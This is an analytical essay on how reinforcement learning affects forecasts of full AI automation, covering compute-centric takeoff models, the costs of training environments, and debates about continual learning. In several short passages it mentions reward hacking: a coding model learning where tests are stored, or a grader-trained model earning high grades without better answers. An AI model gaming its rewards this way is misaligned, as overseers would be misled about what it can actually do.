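How much an extra RL requirement changes the forecast depends on which tasks have it. Simple models spread it over all tasks. Davidson interpolates between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post summarising his study. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), an economic model from Epoch AI that adopts the FLOP gap, uses a straight line, so each additional order of magnitude automates the same share of tasks until none are left. If the requirement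 for full automation rises from 10^36 to 10^40 FLOP in these models, every task between the two ends needs more compute too. Someone who thinks that only the very hardest tasks need large-scale RL would raise the requirement for those tasks alone.

The table applies the rough calculation to three versions of the same 10^40 FLOP requirement. In the third row, AI can do the first 90% of tasks on the original schedule, and only the last 10% need the extra compute. In the fourth row, AI can do half of AI research on the original schedule, but it cannot do the rest until the largest run reaches 10^40 FLOP.

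| Tasks with the extra requirement | Years without feedback | Years with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (full automation at 10^36) | 8 | 3.2 |
| All remaining tasks, spread evenly | 16 | 6.4 |
| The last 10% of tasks | 16 | 3.6 |
| Half of AI research | 16 | 8.5 |

Without feedback, the extra requirement delays full automation by eight years, whichever tasks it applies to. With feedback, the delay is more than five years if the requirement holds up research, but about five months if it applies only to the last tenth of tasks. The delay is shorter in that case because AI is already doing 90% of the research by the time the requirement takes effect, so progress is at least ten times as fast.

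The five-month figure is too optimistic because the calculation lets growth accelerate without limit. Faster research alone wouldn't enable the world to build chip factories or raise money ten times faster. Davidson assumes that machines and equipment must do a fixed share of the work, and guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional capital would raise economic output only about sixfold. Still, it is reasonable to expect a much shorter delay if AI can do nearly all research before it needs the extra RL.

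The delay therefore depends heavily on whether AI research itself needs long, expensive RL. Davidson assumes that research on chips and algorithms is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* gives arguments for and against this assumption. AI research seems to demand deep understanding and creativity, but much of it is coding, which a program can check, and benchmarks make progress fairly easy to measure. Those advantages apply mainly to running experiments. A decision about which line of research deserves six months of work can't be checked as quickly, and if AI can't learn to make such decisions without very costly RL, the last row of the table is closest to what would happen.

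### When near-term estimates change too

The forecast date for early automation stays the same only if the early tasks need no RL beyond what the forecaster has already counted. Developers already use RL to train coding models such as Composer 2, so a strict division between early tasks that need only pretraining and later tasks that need RL is out of date. Suppose RL adds two OOMs to the requirement for early automation and four to the requirement for full automation. At 0.5 OOMs a year, early automation moves from 2030 to 2034 and full automation from 2038 to 2046. If RL added four OOMs to both, both would move by eight years and the gap between them would not change.

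A later date for full automation could also delay early automation by reducing investment. Some of the money for training runs before 2030 comes from people who expect AI to do far more later. If they came to believe that full automation was 16 years further on instead of eight, they might spend less now. Davidson does not model these incentives. The effect could be small, because revenue from early automation might be enough to keep spending high.

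Forecasters can also move the early date by accident, because of how a model defines its inputs. *GATE* has one input for the compute that full automation needs, T, and another for the gap, G. It then calculates the point at which AI starts to automate more than it does today:

compute at the start = T ÷ 10^G

Multiplying T by 10,000 while leaving G unchanged also raises the requirement for the start of automation 10,000 times. To delay only the later tasks, the user also has to raise G by four.

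The Full Takeoff Model has a less obvious version of this problem. Its code calculates the requirements for the easiest tasks from the size of the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, so a user who widens the gap to make the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest ones easier. If full automation requires 10^36 FLOP and the gap is four OOMs, AI that can do 5% of tasks needs about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. If the user raises the requirement for full automation to 10^40 and the gap to eight OOMs, the requirement for 20% stays at 10^32, but the requirement for 5% falls by a factor of almost 30, to about 10^29.

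This matters because the model assumes that investors "wake up" and spend much more when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Raising the full requirement to 10^39 with a gap of seven orders of magnitude brings that moment forward by about two and a half years, so early automation arrives sooner too. This result is a side effect of the formula, and no argument about RL supports it. A forecaster can avoid it by entering the requirements for the easy tasks directly.

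Saying that RL "widens the gap" is also ambiguous. The gap can widen because the requirement for full automation rises or because the requirement for early automation falls, and these changes have opposite effects on when full automation arrives. Davidson finds that lowering the requirement for early automation while holding the requirement for full automation fixed brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. If RL is a demanding separate requirement, it widens the gap by raising the requirement for full automation, which would delay it.

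In Davidson's published results, raising the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP moves full automation from 2044 to 2050. But he also widens the gap between early and full automation from four orders of magnitude to six. Because the gap grows by one order of magnitude less than the requirement, the requirement for early automation also rises tenfold. The six-year delay therefore doesn't isolate the effect of harder late tasks.

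### Reinforcement learning as an added cost

The central example treats RL as a multiplier: full automation costs 10,000 times what it would have cost without it. It may be more accurate to treat RL as a separate bill on top of pretraining, as in the earlier calculation for R1-Zero. The increase in the requirement is then

extra OOMs = log10(1 + RL compute ÷ pretraining compute)

Suppose pretraining needs 10^36 FLOP and RL needs 10^35. The total is 1.1 × 10^36, an increase of 0.04 OOMs. If compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, this delays full automation by about a month. At R1-Zero's share of 3.75%, the delay is 12 days. If RL needs as much compute as pretraining, the delay is about seven months. If RL needs 10^38 FLOP, the total is 1.01 × 10^38, and full automation comes four years later.

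RL compute can grow enormously from a low base and barely affect the forecast until it rivals pretraining compute. During that period, a hundredfold increase in RL compute can require less than a hundredfold increase in total compute. RL could still delay full automation later, even if it caused no delay while it was a small share of the total.

If RL on one kind of work does not help with another, developers may also have to repeat it for each kind. One pretrained model can serve every occupation, but suppose each of 100 occupations needs its own RL run of 10^35 FLOP. A single run would add a month to the forecast, while all 100 would total 10^37 FLOP and add about two years.

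Algorithms for pretraining and RL can also improve at different rates. Effective compute uses a single figure for algorithmic efficiency, but a better way to assign credit in RL may do nothing for pretraining. Suppose physical compute grows by 0.3 OOMs a year and pretraining algorithms improve by 0.2, which gives the usual total of 0.5. If RL algorithms improve by 0.5 OOMs a year, effective compute for RL grows by 0.8. A requirement of 10^36 FLOP for pretraining and 10^38 for RL then delays full automation by about three months, compared with four years if RL algorithms also improve by only 0.2. RL methods are newer and may have more room to improve, but the length of the delay depends heavily on how fast they improve, which nobody has measured well.

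Developers might also need less training compute if they let the finished model think for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks this kind of substitution could lower the training requirement for full automation by one to three OOMs, and that it shortens his forecast by about five years. The reviewer considered the effect important enough to include in the forecasting model by default, with a limit of about three OOMs.

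If longer thinking could replace two of the four extra OOMs in the central example, the delay would fall from eight years to four. But picking the best of 100 answers requires some way to tell which is best, and that is easiest for the tasks that are also easiest to score in RL. A developer who can't write a good grader for a business plan or a research agenda may not be able to choose well among 100 attempts either.

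### Uncertain forecasters and their medians

Most forecasters would give some probability to each possibility, and the way they summarise their uncertainty then makes a large difference. Suppose full automation comes eight years after early automation if RL is not a separate requirement and 16 years after if it is. A forecaster who gives the separate requirement a probability of 0.3 has a mean of

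0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 16 = 10.4 years

If the probability rises to 0.6, the mean increases by 2.4 years to 12.8. The median increases from 8 years to 16 because the longer outcome is now more likely.

A forecaster who starts near 0.5 needs very little evidence to make the jump. Raising the probability from 0.45 to 0.55 also moves the median by eight years, while the mean rises by less than ten months. Real forecasts spread probability over many dates, so their medians move more smoothly. But when a forecast has two clusters of outcomes, a modest change in their relative weight can move the median a long way, and a reader who sees only the median may think the forecaster has found strong new evidence.

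The mean and median also differ in Davidson's results. He ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results on the model's website, gives a median of 2.9 years and a mean of 5.1 years for the time from 20% to 100% automation. The mean is higher because a minority of runs take very long, with a tenth taking more than 12.5 years.

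The median crossing time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years, but the median dates for those two levels, early 2038 and early 2043, are five years apart. The figures differ because the run with the median date for one level is usually not the run with the median date for the other, and because the crossing times leave out the 11% of runs that do not reach full automation by 2100. Anyone comparing two published forecasts needs to check whether the forecasters gave a median crossing time or only two median dates.

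Uncertainty about RL also affects several inputs at once. Davidson treats a high requirement for full automation and a wide gap as correlated, partly because a need for long-horizon training would cause both. If a forecaster decides that this need is less likely but adjusts only the gap, the forecast will still include some very high requirements that were justified by the same need.

### What the calculation leaves out

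The most serious omission from the Full Takeoff Model is the supply of data and environments. Developers need environments as well as compute, so full automation can't happen until they have both.

Suppose full automation needs 1,000 times as many good RL environments as exist at the time of early automation. If the supply doubles every year, reaching that number takes ten years. Compute for the original 10^36 requirement would be ready after eight years, but full automation would still take ten, and faster chips would not help. If the supply doubles every two years, full automation would take 20 years. In both cases RL is a separate bottleneck, even though the effective FLOP gap remains four orders of magnitude.

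Environments also limit how much dropping the compute assumption shortens the forecast. In the central example, lowering the requirement from 10^40 to 10^36 FLOP moved full automation from 16 years after early automation to eight. If the environments take ten years, full automation arrives ten years after early automation instead of eight.

Davidson suggested that a fuller framework might define a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with more and better data. A developer with plenty of compute might then make up for a shortage of data by getting more out of each environment or using AI to write new ones. He expected rising investment and automation to increase the supply of data too, but noted that high-quality data, unlike the other inputs, was not already doubling every one to three years.

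*GATE* has the same limitation. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the model that *GATE* assumes only more compute and better algorithms cause improvement. The guide describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not Epoch's own predictions. When Epoch AI announced the model, it noted that *GATE* also assumes any task can be automated with enough compute and innovation. No value of T represents a task that needs feedback nobody can supply.

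*GATE* points out that effective compute also ignores the distinction between calculations that can run in parallel and those that must run in sequence. This distinction matters most for RL on week-long tasks, where the rounds of practice have to follow one another. *GATE* also notes that algorithmic progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at producing new ones. Measurements based on what models can already do would then exaggerate how quickly developers are approaching full automation.

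The reviewer thought the error could go the other way, because better designs can help more at larger scales. When researchers compared the LSTM, an older type of language model, with the transformer that replaced it, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. At that rate, progress that would take four orders of magnitude more compute with the LSTM would take only about 3.4 with the transformer. A few such improvements would noticeably shorten a wide gap, but the comparison covers only one change of design.

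Nobody has tested the whole model against a long record of events. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, but acknowledged that Davidson had probably chosen some inputs to fit those years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts sixteen main inputs and about fifty others. It suggests that forecasters with this many inputs adjust them, perhaps without noticing, until the result seems sensible.

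A forecaster who drops the extra RL requirement and gets a date that seems too early might then raise the requirement for pretraining or lower the growth rate, and end up near the old date. These adjustments would weaken the effect of any single assumption. To isolate the effect of RL, the forecaster has to change only the RL requirement and publish both results.

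## The case that reinforcement learning will not delay full automation

People who expect no long delay from RL disagree about how much of it the hardest tasks will need. Some think pretraining already gives a model most of the necessary abilities, and a modest amount of RL makes them usable. Others think full automation will take RL on the scale of pretraining, but that developers can pay for it and the resulting skills will carry over to new tasks. On either view, the extra compute is small enough that, at Davidson's average growth rate, RL would delay full automation by no more than about seven months.

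### Abilities from pretraining, reliability from RL

Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, gives a simple version of the view that a modest amount of reinforcement learning (RL) is enough. On this view, current models are already capable enough to attempt tasks such as navigating a banking website, and RL teaches them to complete those tasks well.

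In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling RL at Anthropic, said that in papers from around 2017, an agent's score stayed flat for a long time until it had learned the basic mechanics of its world. A language model skips this stage, he said, because it can already solve some of the tasks. Even training on a single example can produce a jump in its score, since it teaches the model to backtrack and format its answers properly. His colleague Trenton Bricken added that real work offers so many possible actions that steering a model towards the sensible ones is valuable in itself.

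Patel wondered what share of the compute for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, went toward reaching basic competence, but nobody in the conversation had a figure.

In a 2025 podcast with Barnett, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave an example from mathematics. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had solved a hard problem that the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote for a benchmark. Erdil said the model was not especially good at proving the individual steps, but it could recall obscure results, and RL had enabled it to combine them.

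Douglas himself thinks RL can do more than this. He pointed out that it took Go and chess programs beyond any human player, and he regards the compute spent on RL as a rough measure of how much new ability it adds. Experiments on how much ability RL adds have produced conflicting results. Modest RL could be enough even if RL does add some new ability, but only if pretrained models already succeed occasionally at even the hardest tasks, such as a year-long research project.

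### A "GPT-3 moment" for RL

Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually pretrained a language model and then trained it again for each job. GPT-3 could pick up many jobs from a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat the specialised models. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that RL had not yet made this shift, because developers still trained models on narrow tasks in specialised environments, and the skills broke down outside them. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

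The poor generalisation probably occurs because, when there are few environments, habits that work only in those environments earn as much reward as general skills. For example, a coding model might learn where tests are stored in one set of repositories. Once the environments vary enough, that habit no longer earns reward, but checking its work still does in almost all of them. Bricken thinks model size also matters. He and Douglas told Patel that small models use separate neurons for different languages, whereas larger models increasingly share the same internal concepts across languages. A small model may lack the capacity to learn anything broader than the behaviour that earned the reward.

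Barnett and colleagues measure the supply of tasks by how long people would take to do them. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take one person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. By comparison, writing the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training text would take tens of thousands of years. Barnett and colleagues estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and that matching the pretraining budget of a leading model would take about 1,000 times as much compute. If developers repeated each task as often as DeepSeek did, they would need 6,000 years' worth of tasks to reach that scale. The paper treats 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, and compares this to the total effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

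The figure of 10,000 years is how many tasks it would take to use up a certain amount of compute. It doesn't follow that this many tasks would make the skills general, and for that the argument relies on the analogy with GPT-3. Developers would also need only a quarter as many tasks if they made four times as many attempts at each one. The compute target may be too high as well. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. At R1's ratio, RL on that scale would need only about 1,000 years of tasks.

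Barnett and colleagues propose getting the tasks from existing software, a method they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. If the original is a command-line tool that encrypts files, a grader can run it and the copy on the same inputs and compare the outputs. A copy that handles ordinary files but fails on an empty one fails the task, as long as the tests include an empty file. The original program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to work them out by hand. Software is also plentiful on the internet, as text was for pretraining, and developers could move on from small tools to websites, professional applications and games.

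Copying a 10,000-line program could take a person about a month. To do it, a model has to follow instructions closely, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep going when a result merely looks good enough. Many kinds of long tasks require these skills. But Barnett and colleagues concede that thorough tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely need an exact copy. A precise specification also removes one of the hardest parts of many projects, which is deciding what to build.

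The three work at Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial reason to predict that developers will need a great many of them. They do not expect replication training to bring full automation. They think it could produce systems that complete complex software projects from precise designs but remain poor at management and at planning outside software. They see it as a step towards some further method, which they do not describe. Their argument supports the claim that RL can scale, but gives much less reason to think that scaling it would be enough for full automation.

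### Teaching one job at a time

Douglas and Bricken's argument does not depend on skills from RL generalising well. Douglas told Patel that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work given enough of the right data, even if researchers never found better algorithms. Bricken expected this within five years, even if developers had to teach the model each task separately, and Douglas thought the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries involved.

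Patel objected that building a separate environment for every skill could take a decade, whereas people learn a job by doing it. Bricken replied that people need a lot of teaching too, and that somebody opening Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a demonstration. He also noted that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that the largest had around 2 trillion parameters, against perhaps 30 to 300 trillion synapses in a human brain. Douglas said a developer can either pay people to break a task into steps and reward each one, or spend the money on compute and let the model keep trying until it succeeds, as long as the final score is reliable.

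The comparison with salaries is convincing for common jobs. Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model for one occupation. That is a good investment if the occupation employs 10,000 people at $80,000 a year, because their pay totals $800 million annually. It is a poor one for a speciality with 50 people, who together earn $4 million a year. Training models for one job at a time could therefore go well beyond early automation and still leave out many rare tasks and procedures specific to one firm. Full automation includes those, so it would need either broader generalisation or models that learn on the job.

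Patel also asked whether longer tasks would slow training. Bricken answered that people practise the difficult parts of a task separately, and that models could do the same once they had the basics. Douglas thought developers could run enough attempts in parallel for most work, with biology as an exception.

Douglas argued that long tasks can even be easier to score, because it is simple to check whether a website stays up or a business makes money. The difficulty is getting a model to succeed often enough to earn that reward, and he suggested that pretraining on recordings of people's screens might achieve this. He also acknowledged that a model could pursue a goal as broad as making money online in very many harmful ways.

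### The price of environments and rollouts

RL's small share of training compute in early 2025 was partly a choice, because developers wanted to be sure of their methods before paying for a large run. Douglas compared waiting to delaying a space launch because a ship built later will fly faster. Patel recalled Anthropic's chief executive putting the company's spending on RL at about $1 million, when a base model cost hundreds of millions.

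The cost of a large run depends on the price of each task and of each attempt at it. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that training on one hard software task takes $10 to $1,000 of compute, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

A reader commenting on the Redwood Research essay thought this estimate was too low by one or two orders of magnitude, expecting about 100 updates with about 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 in total. But a single update usually covers many tasks (32 in R1-Zero's case), so the 10,000 rollouts would be spread over hundreds of tasks.

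The price of each rollout is a better reason to think the estimate is low. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for its Grok 4 model. They reckoned that a rollout on a leading RL task already ran to about 100,000 tokens and would reach 500,000 within a year, at a cost of $7.50. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run costs

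500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 = $480 per task

A developer who uses the task in five runs spends $2,400 at the retail price. Erdil and colleagues use that price because the developer could have sold the same computing time to customers. If running the model costs the developer a third of the retail price, the total falls to $800, which is within Greenblatt's range.

Erdil and colleagues concluded that developers should buy better tasks, because spending $2,400 of compute on a poor task that cost $100 wastes most of the money. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year the leading developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task. In July 2026 analysts reported a price of more than $10,000 for good software tasks, well above that prediction. But developers still buy in bulk too. According to a podcast from Mechanize, training consumes so many environments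 that labs want cheaper ones in very large quantities, while they will pay more for each test case in an evaluation.

Total spending has risen quickly. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. They compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. Kantrowitz reported in February 2026 that RL had grown from less than a quarter of training work to more than half in about six months at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, from November 2026, cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That estimate covers labelling in general, and the $10 billion that analysts gave in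 July for the labs' data budgets may do so too, so the amount spent on environments alone is uncertain.

These prices give a rough cost for the Mechanize proposal. Ten thousand years of continuous work is about 11 million eight-hour tasks. Buying them at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion. One training run on all of them, at $480 per task, would cost about $5 billion. The largest developers could afford these costs over a few years, particularly if they reused the tasks.

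Much longer tasks would cost far more. A rollout of 100 million tokens, the top of the range that Interconnects expects for the next generation of problems, would cost $1,500 at Grok 4's price. At 64 rollouts per task, each task would cost $96,000, and a run on 100,000 tasks would cost nearly $10 billion. Cheaper tokens and better methods would bring this down, and Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become substantially more compute-efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. Still, RL is much more likely to be affordable for tasks that take a model hours than for tasks that take it weeks.

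Some of the work of building environments is hard to speed up. Barber and Denain found that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. SemiAnalysis describes much of this work as routine engineering that labs outsource because it is slow. Finding suitable tasks also takes a lot of filtering and many trial runs. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL, but Patel and AJ point out that each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach.

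AI can do part of the grading that RL requires. Patel and AJ describe a feedback loop in which RL improves a model's reasoning, the better model grades answers more accurately against a written rubric, and the better grades improve the next round of RL. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for answers about health, which a program cannot simply check. If the loop works well, experts spend their time writing standards that a model can apply many thousands of times. The loop would break if the model learned to get high grades without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking.

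### Better environments and the existing trend

In 2025 some people expected a sudden jump in ability once developers replaced their early, badly made training environments with good ones. Greenblatt thought this unlikely, because better environments had probably already caused much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. He argues that a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each seem dramatic to the people working on them, so developers have to keep finding new ones just to maintain the trend. Putting more effort into environments also means putting less into other work that was probably almost as useful.

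He thought AI had seen perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend, namely deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining. In his view, RL had pushed progress in 2025 somewhat above trend, but not by as much as those breakthroughs. He also expected little from fixing the mistakes that developers make in their largest runs, since even a fourfold gain in effective compute would add only about half a year of progress.

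Models that build their own training environments could speed up reinforcement learning further. Greenblatt guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of good environments, so a model would need to be about 80% reliable on 24-hour tasks to do it mostly alone. He thought that was perhaps three years away. He expected models to help engineers more and more before then, so the gains would be gradual.

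Greenblatt was arguing against expecting faster progress, but his reasoning also counts against a separate delay from RL. If the trend already includes the work of building better environments, a forecaster who extends it has already counted that work and should not add years for it. The argument is good for the tasks the trend covers, but METR's trend mostly covers checkable software tasks, and Greenblatt himself expected usefulness in real work to lag behind performance on those. The trend also includes the one-off gain from raising RL's share of compute. Greenblatt accepted that the trend might level off, and he considered full automation of AI research within three years pretty unlikely even if it held.

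### Whether RL can supply agency

Erdil and Barnett recorded their podcast in March 2025, when they were colleagues at Epoch AI, to find out why their forecasts differed so much. They disagreed mainly about agency, which they defined as making plans, carrying them out and adapting when something unexpected happens. Barnett thought models might acquire it within years, but Erdil expected it to take longer because he had not seen models improve nearly as fast at it as they had at mathematics.

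One of Erdil's examples was a puzzle about numbered files. One file contains a password and the rest are empty, and the model learns that if any file is empty, all the lower-numbered ones are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file. Each command costs money, yet reasoning models opened files at random until they found the password. The puzzle doesn't require a long memory or specialist knowledge. Developers have since replaced those models, but Erdil was more concerned that whenever models mastered one set of puzzles, people found others that were no harder for humans but that the models still couldn't solve.

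Barnett was more impressed by how quickly AI had progressed on benchmarks. He argued that AI had mastered game-playing, then language, then mathematical reasoning in about ten years. If only three or four such areas remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil answered that training compute had grown by about nine orders of magnitude over that period, or three for each area, and would grow by only a little more than three orders of magnitude by 2030. That might be enough for one more area, but he doubted that area would be agency.

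They disagreed less about how RL might help. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of models making and following plans would fix the problem, but nobody had such data, and he did not know what it would cost to produce. Barnett suggested recording people at work. The recordings would only have to make a model succeed occasionally. RL could then teach the rest of the skill, and developers could train later models on the successful rollouts. Erdil asked whether recordings of mathematicians would have worked for mathematics, but agreed that the approach was probably the most promising he could see.

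Barnett identified transfer as the crux, meaning how much of what a model learns in one kind of training helps it with another. A modest number of recordings could be enough if a model can apply its broad knowledge from pretraining when it acts. Otherwise, the model would resemble the StarCraft agents, which excelled only at the one thing they had practised.

Erdil also said he would change his mind if models improved rapidly on an agency benchmark he trusted, or learned to play Pokémon games for which they had never seen a walkthrough. The growth in METR's time horizon since then nearly meets the first condition and supports Barnett's view, at least for software.

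Barnett estimated that developers were then spending 1% to 10% as much on RL as on pretraining. He and Erdil expected fast gains as that gap closed, but they thought AI lacked more than reasoning. They therefore rejected a more optimistic view, which Barnett thought might be popular inside AI companies, that reasoning was the last missing piece and full automation was a couple of years away.

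## The case that language models with reinforcement learning are not enough

Some researchers and commentators doubt that scaling up current forms of pretraining and RL will lead to full automation. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Douglas and Bricken, thinks models also need to learn on the job as people do. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading RL researchers, think AI has to learn mainly from its own experience instead of human text.

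If Patel is right, more RL of the current kind would not bring full automation much closer, because nobody has found the missing method, whereas on Sutton and Silver's view RL would be the main requirement. On both views, a forecast based on effective compute gives only the earliest possible date, because developers also need the right method.

### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that buying environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel fits badly with a belief that full automation is near. He reasons that teaching models each program in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close if they won't. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is close to full automation.

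He sees the same problem in robotics. With very little practice, people can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. But developers still have to collect examples of laundry-folding from a thousand homes, because models can't pick up the skill from a few tries.

Patel answers the objection that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn on the job. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that a lab close to automating AI research would not need to teach its models to make a consultant's slides.

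The point about slides is weak, because a lab can sell a model that makes slides and spend the money on research. The other point is stronger, but a system doesn't have to learn like a child to speed up research that people are already doing. A reader who replied to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that AI that writes all the code and helps analyse experiments might compress the last 5 to 15 years of work on the problem into 1 to 3. That speed-up is a guess, and it would be much smaller if progress depends more on research judgement or scarce chips than on coding.

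The other objection is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that the next lab prepares its slides differently and has other small tasks of its own, and a separate training pipeline for each would not be worth building.

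Suppose the task takes an hour a week from somebody paid $50 an hour, or $2,600 a year. A custom environment that cost $20,000, the going rate for a copy of a website, would take nearly eight years to pay for itself, while one that cost $200 would take a month. Patel's argument therefore holds only if training pipelines stay expensive, and they may not if models learn to build them.

### Why whole jobs are harder than tasks

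Continual learning means improving over a series of tasks while keeping what one already knew. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of this ability, describes it with a general rule:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for whatever the agent keeps outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e for its latest experience. U is the learning method, which updates θ and s. An agent can learn by changing θ, s, or both. Changing the parameters risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the network learned before. The parameters of released models are generally fixed, so these models can learn from a user only through their context and notes.

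In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong, a method that would teach nobody to play.

He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building language-model tools for his own show, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. A model's suggestions became good partway through a session, after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but the next session started from nothing. Automatic summaries preserve only some of what a model has picked up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

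A model might therefore do all of a video editor's tasks tolerably well and still not replace the editor, who after six months knows what the audience likes and what the boss will reject. Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person by 2032. In December he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. His forecast, like those that assume a large RL requirement, has a long gap between useful AI and full automation, but in his, more RL compute would not close the gap.

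Greenblatt agreed in a comment on the June essay that learning on the job is very useful, but he thought models usually failed for other reasons. At the time, they could not match a software engineer given three hours for a task, which he attributed to their being poor agents or getting confused. Three hours is too short for learning on the job to explain much of the difference.

### Whether RL could produce a substitute

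Patel's two cases cover every possibility, since models will either learn on the job soon or they won't. But his conclusions hold only if RL produces no substitute for continual learning, which is a factual question. If such a substitute counted as learning on the job, RL would not have been pointless, because it would have produced the ability. If it didn't count, full automation could be near even though models never learn on the job.

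The reader who replied to Patel's December essay suggested two ways AI could learn the skills a job requires. RL across enough varied environments might produce agents that can enter an unfamiliar workplace, take notes and work out what to do, much as Barnett and colleagues expect from their "GPT-3 moment". Or a large group of AI agents could find out which skills they lack, build environments for practicing them and train the next model in those environments. Even if the model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, 10,000 copies gathering it in parallel would finish in a tenth of the time, or about 18 days for a skill that takes a person six months.

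Greenblatt proposed applying RL to the job itself. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles an RL update. A model could do the same using comments from colleagues and its own assessment of the results. Models are worse than people at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for judging it favourably, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt thinks both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking.

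He also thinks developers can compensate for a lot of inefficiency. He estimates that a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and that the largest training runs will soon use 10^27, over 3,000 times as much. Models can also practise in many environments and share what they learn across copies. He therefore expects full automation of AI research before models learn from examples as efficiently as the best people do.

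Large-scale practice works much better for some skills than for others. Ten thousand copies can practise accounting at once, but they can't all edit Patel's videos. He will comment on a limited number of videos a year, so a model would have to learn his taste from dozens of examples. The reader made a similar concession about winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Patel's objection is strongest for knowledge that only one workplace can supply, where a model would have to use context and notes well instead of relying on large-scale practice.

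### Experience as the main source of learning

Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, and Sutton, his former teacher, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data is running out as a source of progress. They say that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the data that could improve a strong model, and that it doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Their example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through RL.

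They want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, with rewards based on measured results. At present a human expert often rates a model's answer before anybody has tried it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A fitness assistant could instead receive a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user's satisfaction would adjust how much each measurement counted, so a small amount of human judgement could guide a large amount of learning.

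This would help with work that is hard to grade, but it brings back the problem of slow feedback. Exam results and carbon dioxide levels, two other rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest, can take months or years to respond to what an agent does. Training on them directly would involve the long horizons behind Cotra's highest estimates. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could learn a model of the world and use it to predict the effects of an action, which would shorten the wait if the predictions were accurate.

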